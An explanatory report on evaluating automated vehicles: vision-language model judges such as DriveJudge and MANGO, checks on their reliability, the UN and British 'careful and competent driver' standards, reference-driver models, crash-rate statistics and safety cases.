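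Systems from different suppliers may not make independent errors, because they may have trained on the same public photographs. A tester can check by running the systems on a few thousand labelled images. If two systems are each wrong on 4 per cent of the images and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 0.16 per cent. If both are wrong on the same 2 per cent, they share half their errors.

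### DriveJudge

A vision-language model can assess the driving in a scene but may misjudge distances, which a program can measure exactly. The program, however, cannot recognise that roadworks justify crossing a line. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, combines the two. A model decides which driving rules matter in a scene, and fixed programs calculate how well the car followed them.

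The rules come from a widely used score called EPDMS. They cover collisions, time to collision, staying on the drivable area, driving direction, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The model sees four frames, each with a camera view, a map from above and the car's path over the next four seconds. It labels each rule "useful" or "questionable" for judging that scene, without saying whether the car broke it. The final score is

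S = ∏(g s + 1 − g) × (Σ g w s) / (Σ g w)

where s is the car's score on a rule, from 0 to 1, w is the rule's weight, and g is 1 if the model calls the rule useful and 0 if it does not. The product covers collisions, the drivable area and driving direction. The sums cover the other four rules.

Suppose a car crosses the centre line to pass a stopped lorry. It scores 0 for lane keeping, ½ for direction and 1 for everything else. With weights of 5 for time to collision, 5 for progress, 2 for lane keeping and 2 for comfort, the ordinary score is ½ × 12/14 = 0.43. If the model marks lane keeping and direction as questionable, the score becomes 1 × 12/12 = 1.

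#### The labels and the result

The researchers took recordings of human driving and selected parts that scored badly on the rules. Annotators were asked whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances, and answered yes or no. This produced 33,577 labelled two-second windows, of which 15.3 per cent were failures. The test set has 1,083 windows, of which 23.3 per cent are failures.

The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the percentage chance that a randomly chosen reasonable window scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50.

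| Judge | Trained on the labelled windows | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked for a score directly | No | 48.59 |
| DriveJudge's method without training | No | 56.13 |
| Gemini 3.1, asked for a score directly | No | 56.61 |
| EPDMS, the standard rule score | No | 57.67 |
| Vision-language model giving a score directly | Yes | 68.67 |
| DriveJudge, 2 billion parameters | Yes | 77.95 |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | Yes | 78.90 |

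DriveJudge is clearly the best judge on these windows, but much of its lead over the rule score, EPDMS, comes from training. A trained model that gave scores directly already beat EPDMS by 11 points, and adding the rule programs gained another nine. Without training, letting the model choose the rules scored slightly lower than using all of them. GPT-5.4's result is indistinguishable from guessing, since the standard error near chance level is about 2 points for a test set of this size.

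DriveJudge's results are less impressive when measured by accuracy. Its best figure is 84.0 per cent, while a judge that called every window reasonable would be right 76.7 per cent of the time.

#### How fair the test is

The selection of windows puts the rule score, EPDMS, at a disadvantage. In ordinary traffic, EPDMS can separate the many drives that follow the rules from the few that do not. In the selected windows, nearly every drive had already scored badly on some rule, so EPDMS could do little to tell them apart. The result shows that DriveJudge is better at sorting apparent violations, but not how much better it would be on ordinary drives.

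The standard version of EPDMS also partly corrects for rules that do not fit a scene. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains that EPDMS cancels a penalty if the human driver in the recording scored zero on the same rule. The later *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) still uses this filter. Sun and colleagues do not mention the filter. It could not have worked in their main test, which judged the human driver, because it would have excused the driver's own violations.

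Another weakness is that annotators did not label which rules mattered, so the researchers inferred this from the overall verdict. If annotators called a window reasonable, the researchers labelled every rule with a low score "questionable" for training. If annotators called it unreasonable, they labelled all the rules "useful". A model can therefore do well by guessing the verdict and ignoring the rules that contradict it. When it ignores the lane-keeping rule near roadworks, it may not be doing so because of the roadworks.

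The seven rules also leave out traffic lights, which the standard score includes. The paper's examples of unreasonable driving include a car running a red light. If that car otherwise drove smoothly in its lane and hit nothing, no selection from the seven rules could give it a low score.

Sun and colleagues do not report how many people labelled each window or how often they agreed, so readers cannot tell whether 84 per cent accuracy is close to the best possible. The difference between the two labels can be small. Annotators accepted a car that crossed a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck, but rejected one that stayed in the opposite lane "too long".

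In a second test, the judge had to choose the better of two possible paths. DriveJudge agreed with the human-checked label for 82.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 76.3 per cent for an earlier model built for this task and 56.5 per cent for EPDMS. This time the researchers addressed ambiguity by manually removing pairs without a clear preference. That cut the test set from 1,166 pairs to 862, so the result covers only the clearer pairs.

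OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, so the low scores of those two older models do not show how well a current model would judge the same windows.

### Generating checks for robots

In *DriveJudge*, people wrote the programs that check each rule. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) has models write the checks as well. It tests robots controlled by models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The usual oracle for such a robot checks only the result at the end of the task, such as whether a bottle is in the fridge after the robot was instructed to store it there.

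MANGO works in three stages:

1. It breaks a set of instructions into reusable actions, such as "open", "pick up" and "place".
2. It writes a check for each action using functions of the simulator, for example one that reports whether a door is open.
3. It turns each instruction into an ordered list of actions and checks. For the bottle, the robot must open the fridge and pick up the bottle in either order, then place the bottle inside and close the door.

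At each stage one model writes a proposal, others look for particular kinds of mistake, and another accepts it or sends it back.

Of the 340 generated oracles, 303 ran in the simulator. Their verdicts matched those of the hand-written oracles 91 per cent of the time across 2,814 robot runs. MANGO also identified the first failed step in 78 per cent of the 336 failed runs that people inspected on video.

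That last figure was 50 per cent before the researchers corrected two simulator functions. One measured an object's height from the ground, so objects lying on a table counted as lifted. MANGO's checks can be no more reliable than these functions, and a real kitchen has no equivalent function for checking whether a bottle is in the fridge.

The disagreements exposed faults in both MANGO and the hand-written oracle. In 85 runs, MANGO had given a simulator function the wrong details. In others, the hand-written oracle was wrong. For example, it accepted a run in which the robot left a bottle outside a cabinet and the closing door pushed it in. Valle and colleagues count 48 such cases, although their results by task add up to only 25.

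Some disagreements are about the requirement itself. In one task, objects sometimes bounced out of a container after the robot had put them in. MANGO passed these runs and the hand-written oracle failed them. Valle and colleagues consider MANGO's verdict correct because the bounce came from unrealistic physics in the simulator. But someone who asks a robot to put an object in a container probably wants the object to stay there.

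### Testing the judge

A tester can check an automatic judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on a sample of cases. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared several candidate judges with human verdicts on 100 written answers about driving videos and selected DeepSeekV3, which agreed with people at a kappa of 0.96. Using the same sample to choose the best judge and report its score tends to overstate its agreement with people. The judge's results varied by less than 1 per cent over five repetitions, but a judge can make the same mistake every time.

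*Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) avoids the selection problem because the researchers fixed the judge and its instructions before they looked at the human labels. The judge agreed with the human labels on 92 per cent of 200 decisions about a car's direction and speed. Only one person labelled each case, so when the two disagreed, either the judge or the person could have been wrong.

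Some tests of a model used as a judge don't need human verdicts. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, asked six models yes-or-no questions about pictures, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. They then replaced the picture with a blank one, changed the weather in the original, or negated the question. The six models often still gave confident answers about the blank picture, so they were not basing those answers on the image. They also scored close to chance on the negated questions.

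Two of the models had the same accuracy on the bad-weather questions, 66.7 per cent, but made very different errors:

| Model | Right when the answer is "yes" | Right when the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 3B | 67.8% | 65.8% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 43.8% | 85.8% |

All six have only 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the largest models may do much better. But both versions of DriveJudge are in this size range. A tester could check such a judge by shifting the path of a good recorded drive sideways until the car hits a parked van, which should lower the score the judge gives.

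Even a fairly good judge can give a poor estimate of how often a vehicle fails. Let p be the true share of bad drives, h the share of bad drives that the judge flags, and f the share of good drives that it flags by mistake. The share it flags in total is

q = p h + (1 − p) f, so p = (q − f) / (h − f).

Suppose 1 per cent of drives are bad, and the judge flags 90 per cent of the bad ones and 10 per cent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 drives it flags 108, of which nine are bad. A tester who knows both flagging rates exactly can calculate the true 1 per cent. But if the tester believes that the judge flags 9 per cent of good drives instead of 10, the estimate becomes 2.2 per cent. Measuring the flagging rate for good drives to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 good drives with reliable labels.

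The source of those labels also needs checking, and so does each further check. People can check the model, other people can check the first group, and a set of rules can find errors they all missed, as it did in the braking study. In face recognition, this checking can end with a record of who stood in front of the camera. No such record can settle whether overtaking the cyclist was reasonable, so somebody has to decide whose judgement to accept. Using a second model to check the first adds little if both learned from the same people's labels.

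## Deciding whether a vehicle drives as safely as a careful and competent person

A regulator approving a whole vehicle cannot ask people to judge every manoeuvre it might make. Many regulators instead compare the vehicle with a good human driver, whom the UN's rules call "competent and careful" and British law "careful and competent". This sets a standard for safe driving, but the driver is imaginary, so a tester still has to decide what that driver would do, or how often they would crash, and then show that the vehicle does at least as well.

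### What the new UN rules require

In June 2026, the UN forum where governments agree on vehicle rules approved two texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is mainly for countries whose authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has matching technical requirements and also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

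Neither text binds manufacturers everywhere yet. Twelve parties, including China, the EU and the US, established the global regulation by consensus on 24 June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that collects such documents. Each country then decides how much of it to put into national law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. But under a formal United Nations notice (2026), governments have six months from 30 July to object to Regulation No. 185, and more than a fifth of them must object to block it.

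The central requirement of Regulation No. 185 is that, "as a general concept", the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to the British Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes other requirements from the January draft of the global text, including that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system must try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The draft set no quantitative performance requirements. A tester would have to decide, for instance, whether a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag has caused the collision when the driver behind runs into it.

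The drafters left out such criteria on purpose. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the texts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management system (its processes for finding and handling hazards), a safety case, and monitoring of the vehicles in service.

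Some definitions also remain unsettled. In May, experts discussed a proposal to include animals among "other road users". The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether including animals would require a vehicle to respond to insects. The experts agreed to return to the question after the vote.

On 31 May 2026, the UK proposed guidance on the central sentence. Under the proposal, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, taking national differences into account. They could assess the vehicle's behaviour or use a *reference driver*, which is a defined human driver or a mathematical model of one. Later wording adds that no approach is presumed better and that manufacturers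 may combine them. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Two manufacturers could therefore use different tests to claim that they meet the same requirement. One might show that its car avoids more simulated crashes than a model driver, and the other that its car satisfies a driving examiner.

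### Britain's ten principles

In Britain, "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies it to driverless vehicles and requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. Ministers will use the statement when they decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

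The Department for Transport asked for evidence in 2025, but no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged. Most respondents listed behaviours, such as smooth control, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law. Members of the public did the same in six workshops, where they often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. Some respondents wanted a higher standard but described largely the same behaviours for it. Because there was no measurable difference between the two levels, the department proposed the lower one. It argues that the lower standard is still above that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

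The draft statement of June 2026, which was open for consultation until 9 September, turns these behaviours into ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly vulnerable ones
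8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. take account of the territory where it operates

None of the principles contains a number. Some respondents had suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but the department refused for several reasons. Showing that a vehicle meets such a target would take a great deal of data, and British trials are too small to supply it soon. A fair benchmark is hard to set because risk varies between types of road and police collision records are incomplete. Collision figures also arrive too late, because ministers have to decide before the vehicle has driven much without a human.

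These are good reasons not to make a crash rate a condition of authorisation, but weaker reasons for having no target at all. The Act also aims for roads to be safer with self-driving vehicles than without them, and ministers must report on this every year, so they will need some benchmark anyway. Numerical requirements could also cover things other than crashes, such as how closely a vehicle passes cyclists, which engineers can measure without waiting for a collision.

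### Turning "considerate" into a test

The seventh principle includes being "considerate" around pedestrians, cyclists and others. Suppose a tester wants to check whether a vehicle is considerate when it overtakes cyclists. The Highway Code, which the first principle refers to, advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres at speeds of up to 30 mph and more space at higher speeds. The simulated car that left a gap of 1.3 metres would fall short of that advice, but the tester still has several decisions to make.

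| Decision | Possible choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at 40 mph | 2 metres | The Code says only "more space", so another tester might choose 1.7 |
| Where to measure | From the car's mirror to the end of the handlebar | Measuring to the wheel instead would add about 30 cm to every gap |
| How long the car may wait behind | No limit | A car that never overtakes passes |
| How often a gap may be too small | Fewer than 1 overtake in 1,000 | By the 3/n rule, the tester needs about 3,000 overtakes without a failure |
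| Which cyclists to include | Adults and children, by day and night | Each group needs its own tests if the limit applies to each |

A car could meet all these limits and still drive two metres behind a cyclist for a minute before overtaking. Few people would call that considerate, so the tester needs another rule for following distance. The tester can use the principle to decide what matters, but somebody again has to write and defend an intermediate specification to check the car against.

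### Using driving examiners' criteria

Driving examiners already judge whether people drive well enough, so their criteria are an obvious starting point. The Department for Transport reports that Britain's driving test agency has worked with the vehicle approval authority to adapt its examiners' framework to automated vehicles. The authorities will first use it to assess applications for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar method for systems that keep a car in its lane. RDW defines a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to qualify for training as a driving examiner.

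Unlike a formula for the passing distance, examiners can take context into account. They also have a pass mark. To pass the British driving test, a candidate must make no more than 15 minor faults and no serious or dangerous ones. The examiner decides how serious a fault is, so two examiners may still reach different verdicts on the same drive.

A bigger difficulty is that a short test may show less about a machine than about a person. When a learner driver stops properly for one pedestrian, an examiner can reasonably assume that the learner will also recognise a pedestrian in a raincoat. A machine-learning system may not generalise in this way. A short test will also usually miss rare faults. If a vehicle makes a serious fault on one drive in 200, its chance of completing ten examined drives without one is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95 per cent.

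The department expects that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This inference depends on how well the sampled behaviour represents the vehicles' driving in general. A missed fault also matters more in a fleet than in one person's driving, because every vehicle running the same software may share it.

### The reference driver in UN Regulation No. 157

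UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, takes a more mathematical approach. The 2021 text, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, bars the system from causing any collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation's guidance helps to define "preventable" with a model of a competent and careful driver. If the modelled driver would have avoided a collision, the automated vehicle should avoid it too.

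When a vehicle cuts in from the next lane, the model driver does not react until that vehicle has moved more than 0.375 metres sideways from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, or about 7.6 m/s².

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car cuts in at a steady 40 km/h. The gap between them shrinks at 20 km/h, or 5.6 m/s, until the model driver brakes.

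| Stage | Duration | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.40 s | 2.2 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.18 s | 10.0 m |

If the gap is 12 metres when the other car passes the 0.375-metre point, the model driver avoids a collision, so an automated vehicle that hits the other car fails. At 8 metres the model driver crashes too, so under this model the collision is not preventable.

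The same regulation has a direct rule for cut-ins, which gives a different limit. It uses the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, and measures it when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The system must avoid a collision if this time is greater than

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. The rule applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In the example, the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres.

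If the other car takes 0.72 seconds from the 0.375-metre point to this line, the gap shrinks by 4 metres in that time, and the model driver then needs a 6-metre gap at the line. With a 5-metre gap, the model driver would crash, but the direct rule requires the automated vehicle to avoid the collision. A tester therefore has to know which part of the regulation a result refers to, even though both parts give exact numbers.

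The modelled driver may also be less careful than a careful person. Its only response is to brake, and it does so only once the other car has clearly started to move over. A good driver might notice an indicator light, or a lorry holding up the next lane, and slow down beforehand. The model also doesn't describe how to behave around pedestrians or cyclists, since the regulation is for roads where they are not allowed.

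Handling a cut-in also requires more than avoiding the collision. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) reprints a draft rule requiring the vehicle to leave "sufficient space" ahead and readjust the distance if another vehicle cuts in. The reference driver's braking does not determine how quickly the vehicle should restore that space.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's researchers developed a reference driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), that is not restricted to motorways. It represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Few people always drive like this, so it sets a higher standard than the average driver meets.

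NIEON's reaction time varies with how quickly the situation stops matching what the driver expected. If a car ahead brakes gently and then harder, the evidence of danger builds up slowly, so the model responds later. If a car suddenly pulls out of a side road, the surprise is immediate and the model responds sooner. The researchers fitted the timing to recordings of human drivers in real conflicts.

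Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2022) compared NIEON with Waymo's software in computer reconstructions of fatal crashes from an area of Arizona where the company operated. They put one or the other in the place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake.

| Simulated driver | Crashes avoided | Reduction in the risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| NIEON | 62.5% | 84% |
| Waymo's software | 75% | 93% |

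The software avoided more crashes than a demanding reference driver, but the difference was one crash in eight, and the set was small. The set also included only crashes that real drivers had failed to avoid, because conflicts they handled well left no fatal crash to reconstruct. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the software sometimes crashes where an attentive person would easily have coped. To find out, a tester would have to include ordinary near misses and conflicts that the software itself might create.

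Waymo also built the vehicle, the model driver and the simulation. The company has published its method, so others can criticise it, but an outsider would need Waymo's software to repeat the whole comparison.

### How many miles a crash rate needs

Crash statistics avoid the need to define good behaviour, because they count what happened. Their drawback is that serious crashes are rare. Kalra and Paddock, in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher takes

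3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12½ years. Less serious events are more common and need fewer miles.

| Event | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles without the event | Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
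| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

The fleet has to drive further in safer countries. Britain has roughly five deaths per billion vehicle miles, about half the US rate, so the same test would take around 600 million miles. Between 80 and 90 cyclists are killed on British roads each year, while vehicles travel some 330 billion miles. Showing that a fleet was no more dangerous to cyclists would therefore take more than 10 billion miles without a cyclist's death. The British principles rule out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, but testers could not use deaths alone to confirm that a fleet complies in any reasonable time.

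According to EUR-Lex, the EU's 2022 rules supplement performance requirements and tests with the manufacturer's documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk. A footnote suggests, only as an indication, that one death per 10 million hours of operation could serve as an acceptance criterion. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this rate directly, or 900 million miles at an average of 30 mph.

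#### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo's research covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. The Department for Transport quotes reductions, compared with human drivers, of 85 per cent in crashes with serious injuries, 92 per cent in crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent in crashes that injured cyclists. By September 2025, the company had counted 127 million miles.

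Neither distance is enough to demonstrate a low death rate. At the US average, human drivers would have about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet with the same death rate would have a 54 per cent chance of recording no deaths. The required distance also depends on which deaths the test counts. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles stopped at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed somebody. A test that counts every fatal crash involving one of the fleet's vehicles would include this one, although the Waymo was stationary. One death raises the required distance from 275 to about 435 million miles.

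The evidence on injuries is much stronger because there are more of them, but a large percentage reduction can still be based on few crashes. If human drivers would have had 13 serious crashes over some distance and a fleet has two, the reduction is 85 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 44 to 98 per cent. That would be good evidence of an improvement, but not of its exact size.

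A lower injury rate also does not guarantee a lower death rate. A vehicle might avoid nearly all the ordinary collisions caused by inattention and still have a rare fault that leads to very severe ones.

#### Choosing the drivers to compare with

Most published benchmarks include all drivers, but the legal standard refers only to careful and competent ones. Suppose impaired or distracted people drive 10 per cent of all miles and have 40 per cent of the serious crashes. The other drivers have 60 per cent of the crashes on 90 per cent of the miles, so their crash rate is two thirds of the average. A fleet that crashes 20 per cent less often than the average driver would then crash 20 per cent more often than the careful ones. A fleet that crashes 85 per cent less often than average, as in Waymo's figures, would still crash about 78 per cent less often than careful drivers. The choice of benchmark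 could therefore change whether a fleet meets the standard if it is slightly safer than average, but not if it is much safer.

Under the tenth British principle, comparison data should come from similar places and circumstances, and from British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey the traffic rules. Such data will be hard to find. Police may record that a driver in a collision was drunk or on the phone, but nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive without a collision.

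A fair comparison also requires similar cars and streets. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for the overall driving population. The reductions were slightly smaller, at 86 and 90 per cent, when Waymo was compared only with recent car models, which have better brakes and more driver assistance. Matching the driving conditions could make more difference for a fleet that drives only on quiet roads in good weather, if the benchmark included busy roads in winter.

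Differences in reporting can bias the comparison against automated vehicles. US rules require companies to report many minor collisions involving these vehicles, whereas human drivers often do not tell the police about a scraped bumper. Comparing only crashes serious enough to set off an airbag reduces this bias but leaves fewer crashes to count.

#### New software, old miles

A fleet's software may change overnight, whereas a person who has driven safely for ten years will drive much the same way the next morning. The 56.7 million miles come from many software versions, so how far they apply to the latest one depends on what changed.

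If the developer counted only miles since the last major release, it might have 10 million. With no deaths in those miles, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the US average. If it counted all its miles, it would have to argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old ones. It could support that argument by replaying recorded drives and repeating its simulations, but then part of the evidence would come from those tests rather than the crash record.

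A crash record can also fail to show a new fault. Waymo's school bus fault came with a new release and had caused no collisions by the time of the recall, so a monthly crash rate would not have revealed it.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is meant to combine examiners' verdicts, reference drivers and crash rates, since each is incomplete. The manufacturer starts with one overall claim, for example that the vehicle is acceptably safe on certain city streets at up to 30 mph, then breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

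| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle overtakes cyclists considerately | Checks on the passing distance, examined drives | A poorly chosen distance, too few drives |
| It avoids collisions that a good driver would avoid | Simulated cut-ins compared with a reference driver | A simulated car that brakes better than the real one |
| It detects the people it has to respond to | Perception tests in each listed condition | Conditions missing from the list |
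| It crashes less often than careful drivers | Crashes and miles in service | An unsuitable comparison group, older software |
| The company will notice new faults | Audits and incident reports | Faults that cause neither a crash nor a complaint |

This structure lets the manufacturer check one kind of evidence against another. Before launch there are no crash statistics, so the case rests on tests and simulations. Afterwards, the fleet's record shows whether those tests and simulations were realistic. If the simulations predicted two minor collisions in the first million miles and there are nine, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the manufacturer has to find out what was wrong and revise the case.

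Several pieces of evidence that a vehicle is safe may depend on the same assumption. Suppose the simulator gives the planning software a perfect list of nearby vehicles. The car may then avoid every simulated cut-in and still hit a real car that its perception component missed. The claim that the car avoids collisions therefore depends on the claim that it detects other vehicles. A reviewer has to look for such dependencies, because a long list of successful tests does not reveal them.

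#### Letting the manufacturer choose the test

The main objection to this approach is that manufacturers write the safety cases for their own vehicles. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, told regulators that comparison with a hypothetical human driver was not enough without objective criteria. It warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" and asked for independent assessment. It also wanted companies to report whether a remote worker was helping when something went wrong and how many miles their systems drive, since nobody can interpret a crash count without the mileage.

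In the cut-in example, the choice of reference driver can determine whether a vehicle passes. The driver in Regulation No. 157 takes a total of 1.15 seconds to start braking. A manufacturer might instead choose a driver who takes 1.5 seconds and justify this with a study of real motorists. At the same speeds, this driver needs a gap of 11.9 metres instead of 10.0 to avoid a collision. A vehicle that hits a car cutting in 11 metres ahead would then fail against the regulation's driver but pass against the slower one, who could not have avoided the collision either. Sound research on different groups of people could produce either model.

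Supporters of safety cases can reply that a fixed list of public tests would be worse, because it would cover a tiny part of what a vehicle meets on the road and developers could tune their software to pass it. A manufacturer knows its system's weaknesses better than anyone, and a safety case requires it to write down how it has dealt with them. Sidley notes that under the UN rules, authorities can also audit the company and ask for demonstrations or more tests. How well this works depends on whether the authority has the staff and technical knowledge to dispute a reference driver's reaction time. Such scrutiny is harder in the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly investigates after the vehicles are on the road.

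Authorities could also set some of the numbers and leave the rest of the argument to the manufacturer. ETSC, a European road safety organisation, took this position on the draft EU rules, saying that authorities should set the acceptable level of safety, count serious injuries as well as deaths, and make the standard stricter over time. For cut-ins, an authority could publish one reference driver and one range of speeds and gaps, so that different manufacturers' results would be comparable.

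The UN texts allow such additions. The motoring federation FIA described the texts in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029.
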